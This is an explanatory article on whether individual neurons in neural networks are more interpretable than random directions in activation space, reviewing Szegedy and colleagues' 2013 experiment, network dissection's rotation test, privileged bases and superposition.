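# Are individual neurons more interpretable than random directions in activation space?

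## What it means to compare neurons with random directions

An artificial neural network processes its input in a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. Each position in the list is a neuron, or unit, and the number there for a given input is the neuron's activation. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what these numbers represent, have often studied networks one neuron at a time. They find the images or sentences that produce a neuron's highest activations, look for what those have in common, and label the neuron a dog detector or a curve detector, for example.

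The practice assumes that neurons are the right things to look at, which isn't obvious. One could instead inspect a mixture of all the neurons in a layer, each given a randomly chosen weight. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that such mixtures looked as meaningful as single neurons. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, scored whole sets of mixtures numerically and found them less interpretable than the neurons. The disagreement matters in practice because a layer with 256 neurons gives researchers 256 things to study, whereas the mixtures form a continuum, and anyone who gives up on neurons needs some other way to choose among them.

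### Neurons, directions and rotations

Write f(x) for the activations that one layer produces on input x. If the layer has n neurons, f(x) is a vector with n entries, a point in an n-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. This is the layer's activation space. (A convolutional layer slides the same filters across the whole image, and there one filter's output, a channel, counts as one neuron.)

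The activation of neuron i on an input x is the dot product f(x) · eᵢ, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. A direction is any vector v of length one, and its activation is f(x) · v, the sum of the neurons' activations weighted by v₁, v₂, and so on. Neurons are the directions that lie along an axis. Since a direction's activation is also a single number for each input, any method that researchers use on a neuron, such as ranking ten thousand images by its activation and looking at the top ten, also works on a direction.

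A random direction can be generated by drawing n numbers independently from a normal distribution, one for each neuron, and dividing the resulting vector by its length. This procedure favours no direction over another. In a large layer, it almost always produces a mixture of many neurons and practically never anything close to a single neuron. The squared weights must add up to one, so with 256 neurons a typical weight has a size of about 1/16, or 0.06, and the largest is usually only around 0.2.

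A random rotation replaces all the neurons at once with random directions that are perpendicular to one another. These directions are the rows of an n-by-n matrix Q, and Qf(x) gives the layer's activations along them. Bau and colleagues filled a 256-by-256 matrix with normally distributed numbers and applied the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which takes the vectors one by one, subtracts each vector's components along the earlier ones and rescales the remainder to length one. Drawing 256 directions separately would be simpler, but they would be slightly off perpendicular, and together they would preserve some differences between inputs better than others.

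### Why a rotation loses nothing

Because the rows of Q are at right angles and have length one, its transpose undoes it: QᵀQ is the identity matrix. Let g stand for everything in the network after the layer in question, so that the network's output is g(f(x)). Now define a second function, g′(r) = g(Qᵀr), and give it the rotated activations r = Qf(x). Then

g′(r) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)).

The rotated network gives the same output as the original on every input, and it needs no extra components. If the next layer starts by multiplying its input by a weight matrix W, replacing W with WQᵀ is enough. Rotation also preserves dot products, since (Qa) · (Qb) = a · b, so any two inputs stay the same distance apart and clusters of similar inputs remain clusters.

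Rotation preserves information, so if people find twenty readable axes before the rotation and five after it, the difference has to come from how the information lies relative to the axes. Bau and colleagues similarly concluded that two representations can be equally good for classifying images but differ greatly in how much of them a person can read.

The argument's one condition is that Q acts on the layer's final output, after any nonlinear step inside the layer. The section on privileged bases below covers the case where the rotation comes before that step.

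### A layer with two neurons

Suppose a layer has only two neurons. One has activation 1 when the image contains a dog, and the other has activation 1 when it contains a car. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new axes, A and B. Axis A weights both neurons by 0.71 (one over the square root of two). Axis B weights the dog neuron by −0.71 and the car neuron by +0.71.

| Image contains | Dog neuron | Car neuron | Axis A | Axis B |
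|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dog | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| a car | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four rows remain different, so a later layer can still distinguish the cases. Suppose it computes twice the dog neuron minus the car neuron, which gives 2 for a dog and −1 for a car. Weights of 0.71 on A and −2.12 on B give the same results from the rotated readings.

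Axes A and B are harder to interpret. Axis A responds equally to dogs and cars, so its strongest images include both. Axis B is more misleading, and it shows how a random direction can seem more interpretable than it is. Its strongest images are all cars, so someone who looked only at those would label it a car detector. They would miss that dogs drive it negative and that a car with a dog beside it leaves it at zero.

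### Why the comparison needs a random control

Finding a neuron that responds to table lamps doesn't show that neurons are special, because other directions in activation space might match concepts just as often. Bau and colleagues set out two possible explanations for interpretable neurons. In the first, most directions match concepts, so neurons do too. In the second, such directions are rare, and training has led the network to align its axes with them. Under the first explanation, a random rotation should change which concepts appear on the axes but not how many. Under the second, it should reduce the number.

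The idea that any direction might be meaningful was plausible. In word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" gives a usable gender direction, even though no single coordinate has to mean anything. Szegedy and colleagues cited this example in support of their own result.

Human judges also tend to be lenient, because people are good at finding a theme in ten images. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes neurons in BERT, a language model, whose activations appear to encode one simple concept but in fact encode something far more complex. A random control doesn't remove this leniency, but it makes it measurable. A judge who is too generous to neurons should be too generous to random directions as well, so the evidence is the difference between the two scores.

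However, this control compares neurons with a typical direction, not with the best one. If the two-neuron layer had learned A and B as its neurons, a 45-degree rotation would have made it more interpretable. In a layer of 256 neurons, a random rotation would have almost no chance of being the right one.

### Three senses of "privileged basis"

A basis is a set of axes for a space, and the neuron basis has one axis for each neuron. Papers on this question often discuss whether the neuron basis is "privileged", a word they use in at least three senses.

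The architecture can set the neuron basis apart, usually because a nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a basis privileged. The most common nonlinearity of this kind is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In the example above, rotating the dog image gives (0.71, −0.71), and ReLU then changes that to (0.71, 0). Applying ReLU first and rotating afterwards gives (0.71, −0.71). The results differ because ReLU treats the neuron axes differently from A and B. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) proves that an invertible matrix M has a matrix N such that ReLU(Mx) = N ReLU(x) for every x if and only if M just reorders the neurons and multiplies each by a positive number. Without a nonlinearity, M could be any invertible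 matrix.

The special standing of neurons is therefore a design choice. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (Bird, 2026) removes it by using activation functions that rescale the whole activation vector by an amount that depends only on its length. These functions commute with every rotation, so a layer built from them still has coordinates, but its architecture does not single out any axes.

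Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, contain both kinds of space. Each transformer layer includes a feed-forward block, the MLP, whose hidden neurons pass through a coordinatewise nonlinearity. The values after that step, the MLP activations, have an architecturally privileged basis. The residual stream does not. It is the running vector to which each layer adds its output and from which later layers read, and since all the reading and writing goes through weight matrices, one could rotate the stream, adjust the matrices to match and have the same model. (Some authors, Elhage and Hume's group among them, reserve the word "neuron" for the first kind of coordinate.)

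In another sense, a basis is privileged if the learned activations stand out along its axes, regardless of what the architecture predicts. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this with kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. If a model had no preferred axes, the coordinates of a typical activation vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. In the residual stream of a 200-million-parameter transformer, the kurtosis was far higher, and 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values. After a random rotation, the kurtosis dropped to almost exactly 3. They suspected that the cause was Adam, a training algorithm that rescales the update to each weight separately. A follow-up, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, found that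 a small model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent did not develop the effect.

The nonlinearity can produce the same kind of alignment. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained small image autoencoders (networks that compress an image and rebuild it) with activation functions built around a set of directions tilted away from the neuron axes. The activations clustered around those directions rather than the neuron axes.

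In the remaining sense, a basis is privileged if the network's later steps depend on it. The standard axes of a transformer's residual stream stood out in the activation statistics, but the later computation did not depend on them. Elhage and colleagues also trained a transformer with a different fixed random rotation at every point where a layer reads from the stream or writes to it, and it performed essentially as well as the ordinary model. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, found much stronger dependence on the basis in a convolutional image classifier. They rotated a layer's values before the nonlinearity, froze them, and retrained all the later layers. Accuracy fell badly, about as far as if the frozen layers had never been trained.

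More recent evidence comes from circuits, which are small sets of units that can produce a behaviour while all other units are held at their average values. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how the language model Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. Circuits made of MLP activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of the coordinates of the MLP's output, which comes after a further weight matrix. They hypothesise that the coordinatewise nonlinearity explains the difference.

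None of these senses requires that people be able to understand what a neuron represents. A network could depend heavily on its neuron axes even if every neuron responded to an unintelligible mix of things, so evidence for a privileged basis is only indirect evidence that neurons are interpretable.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. The standard example, from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

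One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network stores more features than the layer has neurons by using directions that are not quite at right angles. Each active feature then causes faint false readings of others. The benefit of storing more features outweighs these errors when features are rare enough that two seldom occur together.

A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that a layer uses superposition. Axis A in the two-neuron layer is polysemantic without it, since two features share two dimensions and lie at an angle to the axes. Some rotation will always line the axes up with the features in that case, but no rotation can do so when there are more features than dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes a toy network in which training packed five features into two dimensions as the corners of a pentagon, 72 degrees apart, so that reading off one feature picks up about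 0.31 of each neighbour. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. If a layer packs features this way on a large scale, neurons and random directions are both poor places to look for them, and a comparison only shows which of the two is better.

### How experiments score interpretability

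Interpretability has no unit of measurement, so experiments use proxies. The oldest is inspecting top-activating examples: a person looks at the inputs that activate a direction most strongly and judges whether they share a theme. Bau's group introduced the concept-overlap score, which compares the image regions where a unit is highly active with the regions that human annotators have labelled with a concept. For the explanation score, a language model writes a short description of a neuron from its top-activating text, then uses that description to predict the neuron's activations. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. *Circuit Insights* (2025) identifies this pipeline as the basis of most automated work. A specificity rubric grades how closely the inputs that activate a unit fit its supposed meaning, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) applies one to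 random neurons, among other things.

These measures can give different results for the same direction. Axis B looks like a car detector in the images that activate it most strongly. But the explanation "cars" would correlate only at 0.71 with axis B, and perfectly with the car neuron, over equal numbers of the four kinds of image in the table.

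## The case that neurons are no more interpretable than random directions

Szegedy and colleagues used the oldest of these measures, inspecting top-activating examples. They accepted that single neurons often look meaningful, but random mixtures of neurons looked just as meaningful to them. A theme in a neuron's strongest images therefore gave them no reason to treat the neuron as special. On this view, the meaning lies in how activation vectors are arranged across the whole space, and the neurons are just one of many possible sets of axes for describing that arrangement. The claim is about what people can read from a layer. Whether the network depends on its neurons is a separate question, which researchers study with methods such as switching units off.

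### The 2013 experiment

Szegedy and colleagues challenged the practice of interpreting neurons individually, which came from older computer vision. Engineers there designed image features by hand, such as a histogram of colours, so each number had a known meaning. Later researchers treated the hidden neurons of trained networks the same way, which assumes that the neurons form a "distinguished basis", a set of axes better suited than others to extracting meaning.

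Written as a formula, the practice is to take a set D of images that the network did not see in training and find

x′ = arg max f(x) · eᵢ, over all x in D,

along with other images that come close to the maximum. The experiment replaced the neuron's axis eᵢ with a random direction v:

x′ = arg max f(x) · v, over all x in D.

They did this with two networks. One classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and they searched the MNIST test images. The other was AlexNet, a convolutional network that classifies ImageNet photographs, and they searched ImageNet's validation images. For each network, they printed four rows of images for single neurons and four for random directions, and gave each row a short label. The table paraphrases their labels, and entries side by side are not pairs.

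| Network | Single neurons | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | round stroke at the bottom | straight stroke at the top, or round stroke at the bottom |
| MNIST | round stroke at the top, or straight stroke at the bottom | loop at the lower left |
| MNIST | round stroke at the upper left | round stroke at the top |
| MNIST | diagonal straight stroke | round stroke at the upper right |
| AlexNet | white flowers | white, spread flowers |
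| AlexNet | postures | white dogs |
| AlexNet | round, spiky flowers | spread shapes |
| AlexNet | round green or yellow objects | dogs with brown heads |

The columns would be hard to tell apart without their headings. "White dogs" is, if anything, a clearer label than "postures", and each MNIST column has one either/or label. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that "it is the space, rather than the individual units" that holds the semantic information in a network's high layers. They also thought the result cast doubt on the idea that networks separate the factors that make images differ into different neurons.

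### How much the images can support

The experiment is most convincing as a criticism of the method. If random directions also pass the test, then passing it doesn't show that a neuron is special, even if neurons are in fact special.

Szegedy and colleagues' comparison is weak as a measurement. They report no score, no blinded raters and no count of how many directions they examined. They also don't explain how they picked the sixteen rows of neurons and directions. Later in the paper, by contrast, they show photographs that they altered almost invisibly to make AlexNet misclassify them, and they state that they chose those examples strictly at random.

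Selection matters a great deal with so few examples. If only half of all random directions had a visible theme, anyone could fill four good rows by looking at about eight directions. Even without selection, eight successes out of eight across the two networks would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with nearly a third of random directions having no theme.

The labels also can't show that the two conditions are equal. A row of ten white flowers and a row with seven white dogs out of ten images could both get a clear label, although the first direction is more selective. Szegedy and colleagues write in their abstract that "various methods of unit analysis" found no distinction between units and random combinations, but the experiment they describe uses only one method.

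Someone repeating this experiment would also have to guess which MNIST network and which layer it used. The paper calls the network convolutional when describing the experiment, but its list of MNIST architectures contains only a fully connected network and a classifier trained on top of an autoencoder. The paper later reports having no results yet for convolutional MNIST models, but this applies only to its tests on altered images, so it doesn't contradict the earlier description. The paper defines f(x) only as the activations of "some layer", while its introduction refers to the last feature layer.

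Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that looking at the images that activate a direction most strongly explains the network's behaviour on only a particular subset of inputs. These images may also look coherent for almost any direction, for reasons that have little to do with the direction's meaning, as a later section discusses.

### The argument from word vectors

Besides the images, Szegedy and colleagues pointed to word embeddings as a parallel case, where they thought the conclusion was even stronger.

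*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) tested whether arithmetic on word vectors could solve analogies. To find the word that relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big", Mikolov and colleagues subtracted the vector for "big" from the vector for "biggest", added the vector for "small", and looked for the nearest word, which should be "smallest". Their test set had 19,544 questions on grammar and on facts such as capital cities. The best of their large models answered about 66 per cent correctly, with synonyms counted as mistakes. So some directions in the space represent relations between words.

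This alone doesn't show that the coordinates are meaningless. Addition, subtraction and cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) work the same way after a rotation, so the models would get the same score whether or not their coordinates were readable. The successful directions also weren't random, since each came from the difference between two chosen words.

Szegedy and colleagues therefore added a premise that Mikolov and colleagues do not discuss: word vectors are stable only up to a rotation, so their individual coordinates are unlikely to carry meaning. Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, sets out why. Typical embedding methods learn two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context for other words. Put the word vectors in the rows of a matrix W and the context vectors in the rows of C. The training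 objective depends only on the dot products between them, the entries of WCᵀ. Now rotate both sets by the same matrix Q:

(WQ)(CQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀCᵀ = WCᵀ.

The objective has the same value for W and WQ, so if one solution had a coordinate for gender, there would be infinitely many equally good solutions without one. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) makes this point for most embedding models. It adds that equally optimal solutions can score differently on word-similarity and analogy tests, because some of the permitted transformations stretch the space as well as rotating it. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) proves a similar result for embeddings in prediction models and advises against interpreting their coordinate values.

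Zobnin also trained two models with the same settings on the Russian Wikipedia, listed the 50 highest and 50 lowest words on each coordinate, and paired up the coordinates whose lists overlapped most. The lists overlapped far less for raw coordinates than for the models' leading principal components, the directions along which the word vectors vary most. This suggests that any theme a raw coordinate has in one model is largely an accident of that training run.

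He then went further and proved that, on one measure, rotation never changes average interpretability. The measure gives coordinate k a high score if similar words have similar values on it:

interpₖ = Σᵢⱼ Wᵢₖ Wⱼₖ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ),

where Wᵢ is the vector for word i, scaled to length one. The sum of the scores over all coordinates is the trace of (WᵀW)², the sum of its diagonal entries, and a rotation leaves a trace unchanged. A random set of axes therefore scores exactly as well on average as the original set.

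The theorem holds for any table of numbers, even one with a separate coordinate for every concept. In the dog-and-car layer from the previous section, if we leave out the image with neither a dog nor a car and scale the other three activation vectors to length one, the dog neuron and the car neuron each score 2.5. Axis A, which doesn't distinguish dogs from cars, scores 4, and axis B scores 1. Both pairs average 2.5, but the measure ranks axis A highest. Because the measure can't detect a privileged basis, the theorem isn't evidence that none exists. Zobnin himself suggested comparing the measure with human judgements.

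The larger difficulty is applying the argument to image classifiers. Mikolov and colleagues had removed the nonlinear hidden layer from their models to reduce the computation needed for training, so nothing in the architecture tied the word vectors to particular axes. AlexNet applies ReLU to each neuron separately, which ties its activations to particular axes. Even with word vectors, whose training objective favours no particular axes, the training algorithm can favour some, as Adam appears to do in transformers. Mikolov and colleagues trained their large models with Adagrad, which also adjusts each parameter separately. The argument gives a good reason to distrust the coordinates of word embeddings, but it is only a loose analogy for AlexNet.

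### The argument from distributed representation

Older work also suggests that concepts are unlikely to line up with neurons. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts two ways for a network to store things. In a local representation, each thing has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things.

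Their main argument for the second is efficiency. Suppose a network has to record the position of a dot on a plane with n units that are either on or off. It could divide the plane into n small cells and give each a unit, but then its precision grows only with the square root of n. For a feature with k parameters, it grows with the kth root. Alternatively, each unit can cover a wide circular zone that overlaps many others. The set of active units changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone, and wider zones put more edges in its path. Precision is then proportional to n × rᵏ⁻¹, where r is the radius of the zones. For a feature with six parameters, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as precise, even though each unit on its own is less precise. Hinton and colleagues call this coarse coding, and note that it works only when few features are present at once.

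Distributed patterns also make new concepts easier to learn. A local scheme needs a spare unit that already has the right connections. If a million units each connect at random to ten thousand others, the chance that any of them connects to a particular set of six is about one in a million. A distributed scheme can create a new pattern by slightly adjusting many existing connections. Because similar things have similar patterns, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will automatically raise its estimate that gorillas like them too.

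Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, turned this into an explicit hypothesis about intuitive thinking. He proposed that concepts are complex patterns over many units, and rejected the idea that single units have roughly the meanings of words. Units interact in very simple ways, he argued, so if each stood for an ordinary concept, the system would be too weak for tasks such as answering questions. He presented the hypothesis as part of a research programme and did not claim to have established it.

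If they are right, there may be no neuron for "dog", and a search for one may fail even in a network that recognises dogs perfectly. But even in a thoroughly distributed layer, neurons can be much easier to interpret than random directions. The units in these schemes still have meanings, just not those of everyday words. Hinton and colleagues call them "microfeatures". Smolensky gives an example from a model of English past tenses, whose features include roundedness between a frontal and a back sound. In the coarse code, a unit means that the dot is somewhere in a particular circle, which is easy to state and check. A random direction would add some circles and subtract others with arbitrary weights, and would rarely have such a simple description.

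### How the claim spread

Szegedy and colleagues presented their paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2014. It became famous mainly for the altered images, now called adversarial examples. These probably brought the claim about neurons more readers than eight pairs of image rows would have attracted on their own.

In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2014) called the result "if anything a vindication" of the distributed models of the 1990s. He saw no white-flower cell in the network, just as there are no grandmother cells in the brain. But he thought the evidence was weak on both sides, because people are very good at finding links between random things. In one study he cited, people found themes even in random lists of words. He asked how much meaning they would find in a random collection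 of images of the same size, a control that the original experiment lacked. When he presented the paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, another statistician, Ryan Tibshirani, suggested that the images for single neurons might be more "prototypical" than those for random directions. Short labels would miss this difference of degree.

Others repeated the claim without these reservations. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) says that Szegedy and colleagues "showed" it, and adds that images generated to excite a single neuron often look like odd mixtures of ideas. Surveys have made a similar assumption about word embeddings, where the theoretical argument is stronger. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) calls it unlikely that any one dimension describes positive sentiment, and recommends rotating the space to find more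 meaningful axes before interpreting them.

Bau and colleagues, by contrast, treated the claim as a hypothesis that could fail, and their rotation test went against it.

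## The case that neurons are more interpretable than random directions

To test the 2013 claim, Bau and colleagues introduced the concept-overlap score, which doesn't depend on anyone's impression of a row of pictures. They found that far fewer random directions than neurons matched a concept. This is the main evidence for the view that neurons are more interpretable than random directions. Many neurons can be unreadable under this view, as long as random directions are unreadable more often.

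### How network dissection works

Network dissection relies on a dataset called Broden, which Bau and colleagues assembled from five earlier ones. It covers 1,197 concepts, including 584 kinds of object, 468 kinds of scene and 11 colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, while scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's left front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". The label is just "leg" because Bau and colleagues merged labels that differed only in position, such as left and right.

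For each neuron in a convolutional layer, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run every Broden image through the trained network and record the neuron's activation at each position. This gives a coarse map of where in the image the neuron is active.
2. Find the threshold T that the activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions, counted over the whole dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between grid points with weighted averages. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches T, and call the marked region M(x).
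4. For each concept c, compare M(x) with the region L(x) that has the label c, and compute the concept-overlap score, or intersection over union:

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

5. Label the neuron with its highest-scoring concept, and count it as a detector if the score is above 0.04.

The bars in the formula stand for the number of pixels in a region. The sums run over all images that have at least one label of the same type as c, so images without any texture labels don't count against a texture detector. A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts with at least one detector, so three neurons that all detect dogs add one to the score.

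Each neuron has its own threshold, which marks the top 0.5 per cent of its positions, so the overall size of its activations makes no difference. The same is true of a random direction.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 images of 10,000 pixels each, or ten million pixels in total. A neuron then marks about 50,000 pixels. Suppose also that lamps cover 60,000 pixels, and that 10,000 of the marked pixels lie on lamps. The union is 50,000 + 60,000 − 10,000 = 100,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.10 and the neuron counts as a lamp detector. Other overlaps would give these scores:

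| Marked pixels on lamps | Pixels in the union | IoU | Lamp detector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.100 | yes |
| 4,000 | 106,000 | 0.038 | no |
| 300 (expected by chance) | 109,700 | 0.003 | no |

The cut-off is lenient in that a neuron can pass with less than a tenth of its marked pixels on lamps, but that is still about 14 times the overlap expected by chance.

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed paid raters the 15 images with the patches that most strongly activated a neuron and asked whether a phrase described most of them. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, conv5, people had found a valid description for 194 of the 256 neurons. For these neurons, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. The automatic labels are imperfect, but they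 are best in conv5, the layer that the rotation test used.

### The rotation test

The original test used an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs sorted into 205 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and coasts. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of conv5, mixing them the same way at every position in the image. A fall in the number of matched concepts would suggest that training had aligned the neurons with concepts.

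They drew the rotation Q uniformly from SO(256), the set of all rotations of a 256-dimensional space. The Gram–Schmidt procedure described earlier amounts to writing a matrix A of normally distributed random numbers as A = QR, where R is triangular and has positive numbers on its diagonal. The draw is uniform because independent normal numbers have no preferred direction. Rotating A gives a matrix that was equally likely to come up, so no Q is more likely than any other. (Strictly, half of the matrices made this way also include a reflection, which one can remove by reversing one axis.)

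The rotated layer had 80 per cent fewer unique detectors. This contradicts the idea that any direction is as interpretable as a neuron, at least if "interpretable" means matching a labelled concept. However, the rotated layer still had some detectors, so a researcher who inspected enough random directions would find convincing examples.

Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, written Q^α, with α running from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation Q). Any rotation of a 256-dimensional space can be broken down into separate turns in 128 planes, and Q^α turns each plane by the fraction α of its full angle. For a typical Q, the angles are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 180 degrees, so the average weight that a partly rotated axis keeps on its original neuron is

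sin(πα) / (πα).

This is about 0.94 at α = 0.2, 0.76 at 0.4, 0.50 at 0.6 and 0.23 at 0.8. The number of unique detectors fell as α increased. So mixing other neurons into an axis made it less likely to match a concept, even when the original neuron still had the largest weight.

One could object that the rotated axes still contained good detectors that fell just short of the cut-off. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the study, compared the best neuron for each of five concepts with the best rotated direction for the same concept. The neuron had the higher IoU for most of them. (For some, such as heads, the rotated direction's top images looked very consistent even though its IoU was lower, a discrepancy that a later section discusses.)

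### Repeats and retraining

In the longer version, Zhou and colleagues also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two more AlexNets, one trained on Places365, a larger set of scenes, and the other on ImageNet, whose photographs are sorted by their main object. The number of unique detectors fell in both networks, but it fell more in the Places365 network. They attribute the larger drop to that network having more detectors to start with.

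They also tested whether a network could still learn from the rotated activations. The next layer can undo a rotation in principle, but training might not find the weights that do so. They froze the Places365 network up to pool5 (the output of conv5 after its nonlinearity and pooling) and retrained the three layers above it from scratch, once on the original pool5 activations and once on randomly rotated ones.

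| Version of the network | Accuracy on Places365 |
|---|---|
| Before retraining | 50.3% |
| Top layers retrained, no rotation | 51.9% |
| Top layers retrained on rotated activations | 51.7% |

The rotation cost 0.2 percentage points at most, and a difference that small could be due to chance variation between training runs. So the rotated layer had far fewer readable axes but was practically as useful for classification. (The large loss of accuracy that Brown and colleagues found came from rotating a layer before its nonlinearity, so it doesn't conflict with this result.)

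The retraining result doesn't explain why the neurons matched concepts. Bau and colleagues proposed that learning "converges to a special basis", and there is some evidence for this. In the Places205 network, detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 of the 300,000 training iterations. Three copies trained from different random weights ended up with similar numbers of detectors.

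Studies that don't use labelled concepts also support this view. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared separately trained image classifiers and found that their neuron axes matched one another better than chance. We wouldn't expect this if training were equally likely to produce any rotation of a layer. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that switching off single neurons had more class-specific effects than switching off random directions, though the difference in overall accuracy was small.

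However, Bau and colleagues call the observations of interpretable units so far "just a hint" on their project page. They add that it isn't yet fully clear whether or how such units are evidence of a disentangled representation, in which separate variables stand for separate factors in the data.

### The effect of batch normalisation

If the alignment comes from training, changes to the training method might weaken it. Bau and colleagues found that batch normalisation seemed to do this. This common technique speeds up training by rescaling each neuron's values to a standard mean and spread. When they added it to every convolutional layer of the Places205 AlexNet, accuracy rose from about 50.0 to 50.5 per cent, but the number of unique detectors dropped markedly.

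They offered an explanation, which they described as an intuition and didn't test. Batch normalisation "whitens" the activations by evening out differences in scale, they suggested, and this might let the network rotate its axes easily during training. The result would resemble the random rotations in their test.

There are reasons to doubt it. Batch normalisation treats each neuron separately, whereas full whitening would also remove correlations between neurons. Godfrey and colleagues worked out which changes to a ReLU network's weights leave its output the same, and found that batch normalisation adds only the freedom to rescale individual neurons, not to rotate them. Batch normalisation could still have an indirect effect by changing how training proceeds, but this finding rules out the most obvious mechanism.

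Batch normalisation also doesn't prevent a network from having many detectors. ResNet-152, which uses it throughout, had the most unique detectors of the architectures Zhou and colleagues compared. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since ResNet-152's last convolutional layer has 2,048 neurons and AlexNet's has 256. A VGG network had the most unique detectors per neuron.

### Objections to the test

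In slides for a computer vision course at the University of Texas, Thomas Crosley and Wonjoon Goo raised the concern that a single rotation might have given an unusual result. They pointed out that the outcome depends on the matrix, since a 90-degree turn between two axes essentially swaps two neurons, and asked for repeated tests with means and standard deviations. The ten repeats on each of two networks largely resolve this concern. The original test was also less fragile than it sounds, because one rotation of conv5 gives 256 random directions, and a random rotation has practically no chance of coming close to a swap.

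Crosley and Goo also ran a small check in which they took images of one concept at a time and computed the direction along which the activations varied most. For birds, this direction lay close to a single neuron, but for trains no neuron stood out, and they concluded that the evidence "seems mixed". Two concepts are too few to show how common either case is. The direction of greatest variation among train images may also reflect how trains differ from one another, rather than what separates trains from everything else. Still, the train result raises the possibility that a well-chosen combination of neurons matches some concepts better than any single neuron does.

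Broden's limited list of concepts is a more serious problem. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron will score badly if it matches an understandable concept that Broden lacks, so the number of detectors is an underestimate. This would bias the comparison only if random directions matched missing concepts more often than neurons did.

Network dissection might miss some interpretable directions, because every Broden concept corresponds to an English word, and a mixture of neurons might well respond to something that people can recognise but have no single word for. Several of the labels that Szegedy and colleagues gave to their random directions, such as "spread shapes" and "dogs with brown heads", describe things like this. Network dissection would label the "dogs with brown heads" direction as dogs or heads at best, and only if the overlap was large enough. However, some of their labels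 for single neurons, such as "round green or yellow objects", have the same problem, so it isn't obvious whether the method underrates neurons or random directions more.

A longer list of concepts would help address this objection. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) scored neurons against 1,825 concepts, using a segmentation model to label each pixel of an image instead of relying on hand-labelled regions. In the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier, the 512 neurons matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Settling the objection would require rotating the layer and testing whether random directions benefit from the extra concepts as much as neurons do.

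Counting unique concepts could also distort the result. In an invented example, a layer has 100 detectors covering 50 concepts, and after rotation it has 60 detectors covering 10. The number of unique concepts has fallen by 80 per cent, but the number of detectors has fallen by only 40 per cent. This could happen in practice if many random mixtures picked up the same few common concepts. Counting unique concepts could also understate the drop, since ten dog neurons count the same as one.

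Zhou and colleagues prefer to count unique detectors because that number reflects the variety of concepts in a layer. The proportion of interpretable axes is a better measure of whether an individual neuron is more likely to be interpretable than an individual random direction. Godfrey and colleagues reported that proportion when they repeated the test on a ResNet-50, a more recent image classifier, and it also fell with rotation. The basic result therefore doesn't depend on counting unique concepts, although the 80 per cent figure might.

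The cut-off of 0.04 is also arbitrary. Bau and colleagues reply that other values change the number of detectors but not the order in which networks rank. They don't say how the 80 per cent figure would change. If many rotated axes scored 0.03, a slightly lower cut-off would shrink the gap considerably.

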